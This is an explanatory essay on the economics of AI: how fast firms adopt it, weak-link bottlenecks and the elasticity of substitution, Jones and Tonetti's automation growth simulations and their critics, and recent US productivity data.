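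Start-ups seem to save on staff more by building AI into what they sell than by giving their own employees AI tools. Whether that puts pressure on old firms depends on who the start-ups' customers are. A start-up that sells AI bookkeeping software to accountants has to wait for them to adopt it, but one that does the books for the accountants' clients competes with the accountants directly, and those who don't respond lose business.

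Start-ups can change quickly. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) finds that start-ups whose work overlapped most with generative AI's capabilities cut staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior and implementation roles, then became more productive and grew faster. Venture capitalists began making smaller and more frequent investments, which helped more new firms start. But ChatGPT came out during a wave of job cuts in the technology industry, which may have hit the same start-ups hardest.

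Many large established firms have also bought ChatGPT Enterprise. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers in organisations that had it sent many more messages than senior ones. AI-native start-ups employ relatively few early-career workers. Established companies may be adding AI to existing jobs while start-ups design different ones.

### An earlier change that made AI easier

Competition for workers can also push established firms to change. During the pandemic, many firms offered remote work partly because other employers in the same labour markets did. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) used differences in this pressure to test whether remote work made firms more likely to adopt generative AI later.

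A rise of 10 percentage points in the remote share of a firm's job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 increased the share that mentioned generative AI in 2023 and 2024 by 0.4 points. Between occupations in the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. Schubert argues that remote work made firms invest in data systems and security and hire more technical and managerial staff. They had therefore made some of the complementary investment for AI before generative AI was widely available.

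The effect was larger at firms that required staff to return to the office. Schubert takes this requirement as a sign that remote work had gone badly, and suggests that these firms used AI to make up for it. But it could also mean that their managers like to impose changes of any kind.

Job advertisements record what a firm officially wants, so they miss employees who use AI on their own. A more serious concern is that places where many employers offer remote work may also have more technology firms, and AI might have spread early there regardless of remote work. Schubert adjusts for each firm's industry and earlier technical skills, and gets similar results using long commutes as the source of pressure for remote work. Comparing occupations within the same firm also helps, because it removes anything that affects the whole firm equally.

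If Schubert is right, established firms that have recently made a big change can adopt the next one sooner. Those that avoided the first change fall further behind and become easier for a new competitor to beat.

### Where new firms can enter

New firms can enter most quickly where a small team can serve customers straight away, as in software, design, translation or marketing. They need little equipment and usually no licence, and a customer can try them on one small job. If AI makes such firms much cheaper, established ones may have only a few years to respond.

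Licences slow the entry of new firms and may also make it less effective at spreading AI. A new clinic has to employ licensed doctors, and it faces the same liability rules for AI as an old hospital. If those rules keep the hospital from using AI, the clinic will have the same problem, just as Inland's new mine had the same union contract as its neighbours.

High capital requirements also protect old firms, which have already paid for their plants. Suppose an old plant makes a product for $60 a unit in running costs. A new plant designed around AI could make it for $40, but building the plant adds $30 a unit, for a total of $70. The old firm can sell at $65 and still cover its running costs, while the newcomer would lose money at that price. The newcomer has to wait until the old plant wears out or AI cuts costs further.

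Trust can keep customers with an old firm even when a new one is cheaper. A company might pay its auditor $200,000 a year when an AI-native firm would charge $150,000. If the company thinks the new firm is two percentage points more likely to miss an error that would cost $5 million, the added expected loss is $100,000, twice the saving. The new firm may be more accurate, but it needs several years of good audits to prove it. It could shorten the wait by insuring its clients against mistakes, if an insurer trusted it enough to provide the coverage.

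Buying an established firm avoids many of these barriers, because the new owner acquires the plant, the customers and often the licences. But the new owner also acquires the staff and systems that made the firm slow. The new managers at Robe River won most of their disputes with the union and the regional government within a few months. However, they were mainly changing who was allowed to do which job, which takes much less time than rebuilding a bank's computer systems.

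## Whether faster adoption would bring much faster growth

Even if competition forced every firm to adopt AI tomorrow, growth might rise only a little, because output also depends on tasks that AI can't do. A builder who gets architects' drawings for free still has to pay for the bricklaying, and can't build more houses without more of it.

Economists call bricklaying in this example a weak link. Because production requires it, it limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. The idea owes much to a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, one of the economists behind the fertiliser trials in Kenya. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains that the model is named after the O-rings, or rubber seals, on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after the seals turned brittle in the cold and leaked.

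### What an unlimited supply of one task is worth

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Enough of one task can make up for a lack of another if the elasticity is above one, but every task is essential if it is below one. At zero, production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for each frame.

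The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use this number to work out what free and unlimited AI would be worth, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). In a simple version, X is the output of the tasks that AI takes over, Z is the output of all the other tasks, and s is the elasticity of substitution. Total output Y is then given by

Y^r = X^r + Z^r, where r = (s − 1)/s

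If s is below one, r is negative. In a competitive economy, each group of tasks earns a share of income equal to its share of the sum on the right. So if the AI tasks account for a share c of all costs, the others account for

1 − c = (Z/Y)^r

Now let X grow without limit. Because r is negative, X^r shrinks to zero, and total output rises from Y to Z. It has grown by the factor

Z/Y = (1 − c)^(1/r) = (1 − c)^(s/(s−1))

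When s is one half, this is 1/(1 − c). Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. The gain would happen once, and growth would then return to its old rate. If AI made tasks worth half of GDP unlimited and free, output would double.

The result is very sensitive to s:

| Tasks that become unlimited | Gain if s = 0.2 | Gain if s = 0.3 | Gain if s = 0.5 | Gain if s = 0.75 |
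|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| A third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use the middle row to represent all work that people could do remotely at a computer. They prefer a value of 0.3 for s, and so conclude that even an unlimited amount of this work, done for free, would make the country less than 20% richer.

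Faster adoption would only bring this gain forward. If all 19% arrived within two years, it would add about 9 percentage points to annual growth, but only for those two years.

The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, as if the people whose work AI took over then did nothing. Suppose they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. The output of those tasks would then rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − c), and the 19% gain would become 78%. Narayanan's software engineer gains in this way, using the time saved on coding to do more of the rest of the job. But an accountant would have to retrain to work as an electrician, so the economy would get the extra gain only as fast as people retrained.

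### How easily tasks replace each other

The evidence that s is below one is fairly good, but it comes from the past and is mostly indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of estimates of how easily machines replace workers in general, which average 0.3, and newer studies that range from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that s must be lower than these estimates, because firms can also respond to cheap machines by giving them new tasks, which makes workers look easier to replace.

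The share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing has become much cheaper and a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This also suggests that computing can't easily replace other inputs. Otherwise, businesses should have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as it got cheaper. But the share had risen from 3.7% during the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper, so a falling price doesn't always lower the share. Firms may have been finding new uses for computers faster in those years.

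*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that computers can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) extremely quickly, but a human researcher still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also points out that American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. He thinks it's possible that all of these inventions were needed just to keep growth at 2%, and that AI will only help maintain that rate, but he expects AI to do more.

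### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much past growth came from machines taking over tasks. They treat the economy as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines, and assume that firms switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper. So slow adoption does not cause the slow growth in their model.

A firm gains nothing by replacing a person with a machine that costs the same. Suppose each can do a job for $20. If the machine's cost then falls by 3.6% a year while the person's stays the same, the machine can do the job for about $14 after ten years. A firm that waited those ten years to switch would immediately save about $6 per job. Many real firms are slow to adopt, so faster adoption could bring a jump in output, but the jump would only make up for gains those firms had missed.

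Jones and Tonetti use official figures on output, workers, equipment and incomes in American private business from 1950 to 2023, when total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year. They estimate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had used the improving machines only for tasks that machines already did in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth would not have happened. Better machines for a third of the tasks would soon have stopped raising productivity, because people would still have done the rest at much the same pace.

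This assumes machines would have improved just as quickly even if nobody could put them to new uses. But inventors would presumably have tried less hard, so real growth might have fallen even further.

The weakest part of the study is its count of automated tasks. No official statistics record the share of tasks done by machines, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and estimate how automated each was at ten-year intervals. They call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to check that the answers are consistent. In their published instructions for the car industry, they ask about "the fraction of farms that have automated the task", wording apparently left over from the version for agriculture.

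The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Halving that rate cuts the machines' estimated advantage over people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Lowering s to 0.1 matters less, since at least 57% of productivity growth would still depend on new automation. The estimates also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, which used a slightly different comparison, put the machines' advantage at 5 points or more across the industries they studied, while the March draft put it at 3 or more.

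### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Machines help produce ideas, ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In one run of the model, AI continues the past trend of automation. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

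In the first simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at the present growth rate. In the second simulation, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must keep doing some essential tasks forever. Infinite income is possible only in the model, which has no limits on land or energy to stop the acceleration.

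Newer results show even faster growth. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones shows growth in the second simulation reaching 13% a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post critical of the model, puts this in 2040. Reaching 13% a year within 14 years would be too fast to count as gradual growth, but still below the usual threshold for explosive growth, about 30% a year.

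The first simulation is also less reassuring for sceptics in the very long run. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation with a number, Φ. Below one, growth eventually settles at

g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. At one or above, it never settles. They estimate Φ at 0.95 for the first simulation. With a population growing at 1% a year, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, although the approach takes centuries. For the second simulation, Φ is about 2.

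Because Φ is so close to one in the first simulation, small errors in it greatly change the long-run growth rate. A Φ of 0.90 would lower that rate to 9%, and 0.97 would raise it to 32%. Since Φ depends directly on how fast machines take over tasks, these long-run figures also depend on ChatGPT's answers. The prediction of slow growth over the next few decades is much less sensitive to such errors, provided that automation continues at anything like its past pace.

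### Aiming inventions at the bottleneck

Critics mostly accept the history but doubt that AI will behave like earlier machines. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey notes that an economist could have built the same model ten years earlier, and suggests several changes that could make growth faster.

One change to the model would be to let inventors choose what to work on. In the model, a new idea improves machines for all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, companies have the most to gain from fixing whatever is holding everything else back. Suppose s is one half, and the AI tasks and the remaining tasks each account for half of costs. Doubling the output of the remaining tasks then raises total output by a third. Once AI has made the output of its own tasks unlimited, the same doubling doubles total output, so the reward for improving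 the remaining tasks has tripled.

However, a large reward doesn't guarantee an invention. Schools and hospitals have been expensive for a long time, and anyone who found a way to run them with half the staff could have made a fortune. Coey's argument is stronger if AI makes inventing easier, which he thinks is likely. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments, whereas the model assumes research keeps working as it did in the past.

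Coey also proposes adding digital workers, which drive explosive growth in other models. But digital workers remove only the weak links they can work on, so a million digital programmers would not relieve a care home's shortage of nurses.

The same limit applies to AI that improves AI. Coey rightly objects that the model lumps ideas about AI together with all other ideas, so it can't represent an AI system that rapidly designs a better one. But if the better system still can't do the remaining tasks, the formula gives the same disappointing result. Self-improvement would raise growth a lot only if it also helped AI take over those tasks sooner.

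His last suggestion is that AI could speed up tasks that stay with people. A nurse with a good AI assistant, for example, might look after more patients. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by only 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. In their model, if some tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to this rate, so it would settle at 3% if AI helped people improve by 3% a year. Coey admits that it is "vastly easier to suggest extensions" than to build models with them, and he doesn't estimate how much his changes would add.

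### A model with weaker bottlenecks

Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu studied explosive growth, built another model, called GATE. Potlogea and Ho (2025) use it in *AI and explosive growth redux* to argue that weak links, which they call Baumol effects after the economist William Baumol, are overrated. In GATE, world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do just 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year at some point between 50% and 70% of tasks.

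Much of the difference comes from the choice of s. GATE's standard setting corresponds to an s of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use. By the formula above, if the tasks that account for 30% of costs became unlimited, output would rise by 17% when s is 0.3, but by about 70% when s is 0.6. In GATE, companies can also build AI workers very quickly. Potlogea and Ho report that even much stronger bottlenecks usually didn't rule out a large acceleration.

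In one version of the model, investors are unsure how far automation can go, AI developers keep only part of the value they create, and people whose work AI takes over can't move to other tasks. Even with these obstacles, growth reaches 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak.

However, GATE makes some predictions that its own developers don't believe. In its standard version, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when a $500 billion project was considered enormous. They aren't sure why actual investment is so much lower. One possibility they mention is that investors see obstacles that the model leaves out.

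GATE leaves out the time that technologies take to spread, so its results are closer to a picture of instant adoption than to a forecast. It also leaves out the robots that AI would need for manual work, so physical tasks, the most obvious weak links, do not slow growth in the model. But it also omits gains in total factor productivity from new ideas, which would make growth faster.

### If no task stays with people

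All these limits change if AI and robots can do everything. As c approaches one, the gain in the formula grows without limit. With s at 0.3, making the tasks behind 90% of costs unlimited multiplies output by 2.7. At 99% the factor is 7.2, and at 99.9% it is 19. An economy could therefore automate nearly everything and see only moderate growth, then speed up enormously as the last tasks were automated.

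In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation leads to explosive growth, because the economy no longer needs any input that it can't produce more of. If people must keep even 3% of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. But if AI continues the past trend in automation, growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years, so no one could tell from growth figures in 2050 which path the economy was on.

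Jones and Tonetti suggest that people are likely to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. He or she thinks robots mainly need better hardware and more training, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy and other physical limits would then be the weak links, rather than how well machines can replace people.

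This shifts the disagreement from economics to robotics. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they can't show whether automation has sped up since then. But the blogger's date for capable robots is a guess based on rapid progress in other kinds of AI, and success at computer work may not carry over to construction.

People may also keep doing some tasks after machines can do them. If the law requires a doctor to approve every prescription, the doctor's time remains a weak link however good the AI is. Slow adoption and weak links are therefore partly the same problem, and changing the law could remove both.

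### Forecasts for the next ten years

Economists' forecasts of AI-driven growth over the next decade differ by a factor of ten, even when their methods are similar. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on them. For example, if AI takes over tasks that make up 5% of costs and makes them 14% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.7%. This shortcut, known as Hulten's theorem, works well for small changes.

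According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu assumes that AI will be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. A summary of his paper gives his upper estimate as a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate that GDP will rise by 1.1 to 1.6% over the same period.

Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's figures and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would raise productivity by about 7% over ten years. Their forecast differs from Acemoglu's mainly in how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each, so weak links explain little of the gap.

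Acemoglu's estimate is low partly because he leaves out gains from better science, which he thinks may take more than ten years to appear. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that if large gains arrive in years 10 to 15, the forecast is misleading even if literally correct. Acemoglu's assumption about tasks also predates the AI agents of 2026, which could match professionals on two in five freelance projects. A firm might still not find it profitable to use them for the same share of its own work.

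*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts from five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run. The experts expected considerably larger effects if AI came to surpass people at many mental and physical tasks.

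### What the productivity figures show so far

American output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1%. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, which is well above the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

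These figures show that the American economy has so far not followed Jones and Tonetti's second simulation, which starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2% a year. They are much less useful for choosing between the other forecasts, because nobody can observe how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Growth of 2.4% could be 2.3% from ordinary causes plus the tiny effect that Acemoglu expects, or 1.7% plus the effect that Aghion and Bunel expect.

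The revision alone changed the yearly figure by 0.3 percentage points, more than four times what Acemoglu expects AI to add in a year. It also raised third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that the quarterly figures are volatile, though the surge could explain why employers added few jobs while GDP grew quickly. Over the year, output per hour rose by 5.0% in non-financial corporations but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing, so the measured growth depends on which sector is chosen.

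The timing doesn't point clearly to AI either. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), the economist Chad Syverson dates the faster growth to mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small. Americans were also starting more businesses and changing jobs more often after the pandemic, which may have raised productivity. AI could have become the cause since then. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that productivity is on its strongest trend since 1997–2005 but that AI adoption remains limited, with early signs of benefit at a few large firms outside technology.

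If AI caused the speedup in productivity, the speedup should have been largest in the industries that use AI most. Syverson found such a link, but it was too weak to rule out chance. The link is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity sped up even though few retailers used AI, but he warns against dropping an industry because it doesn't fit.

The official figures may also understate AI's effect while firms spend time on training and redesign, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. But output per hour can rise simply because firms buy more equipment, even if they don't use it any better. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* predicts that any lasting effects will take years to appear in productivity data.

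Even perfect data could not yet show whether growth will be gradual or abrupt, because most people who expect abrupt growth expect it only after AI can do nearly everything, and Jones and Tonetti also predict a slow start. The division of income might offer an earlier clue. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share of income that goes to owners of machines rises towards 100% if machines take over every task, but falls towards zero if some essential tasks always need people.

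Workers' share of output was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That is consistent with a move towards full automation, but also with profits rising for other reasons, such as weaker competition. In the model's intermediate case, where machines take over nearly all work but never all of it, growth speeds up while the share stays about the same.
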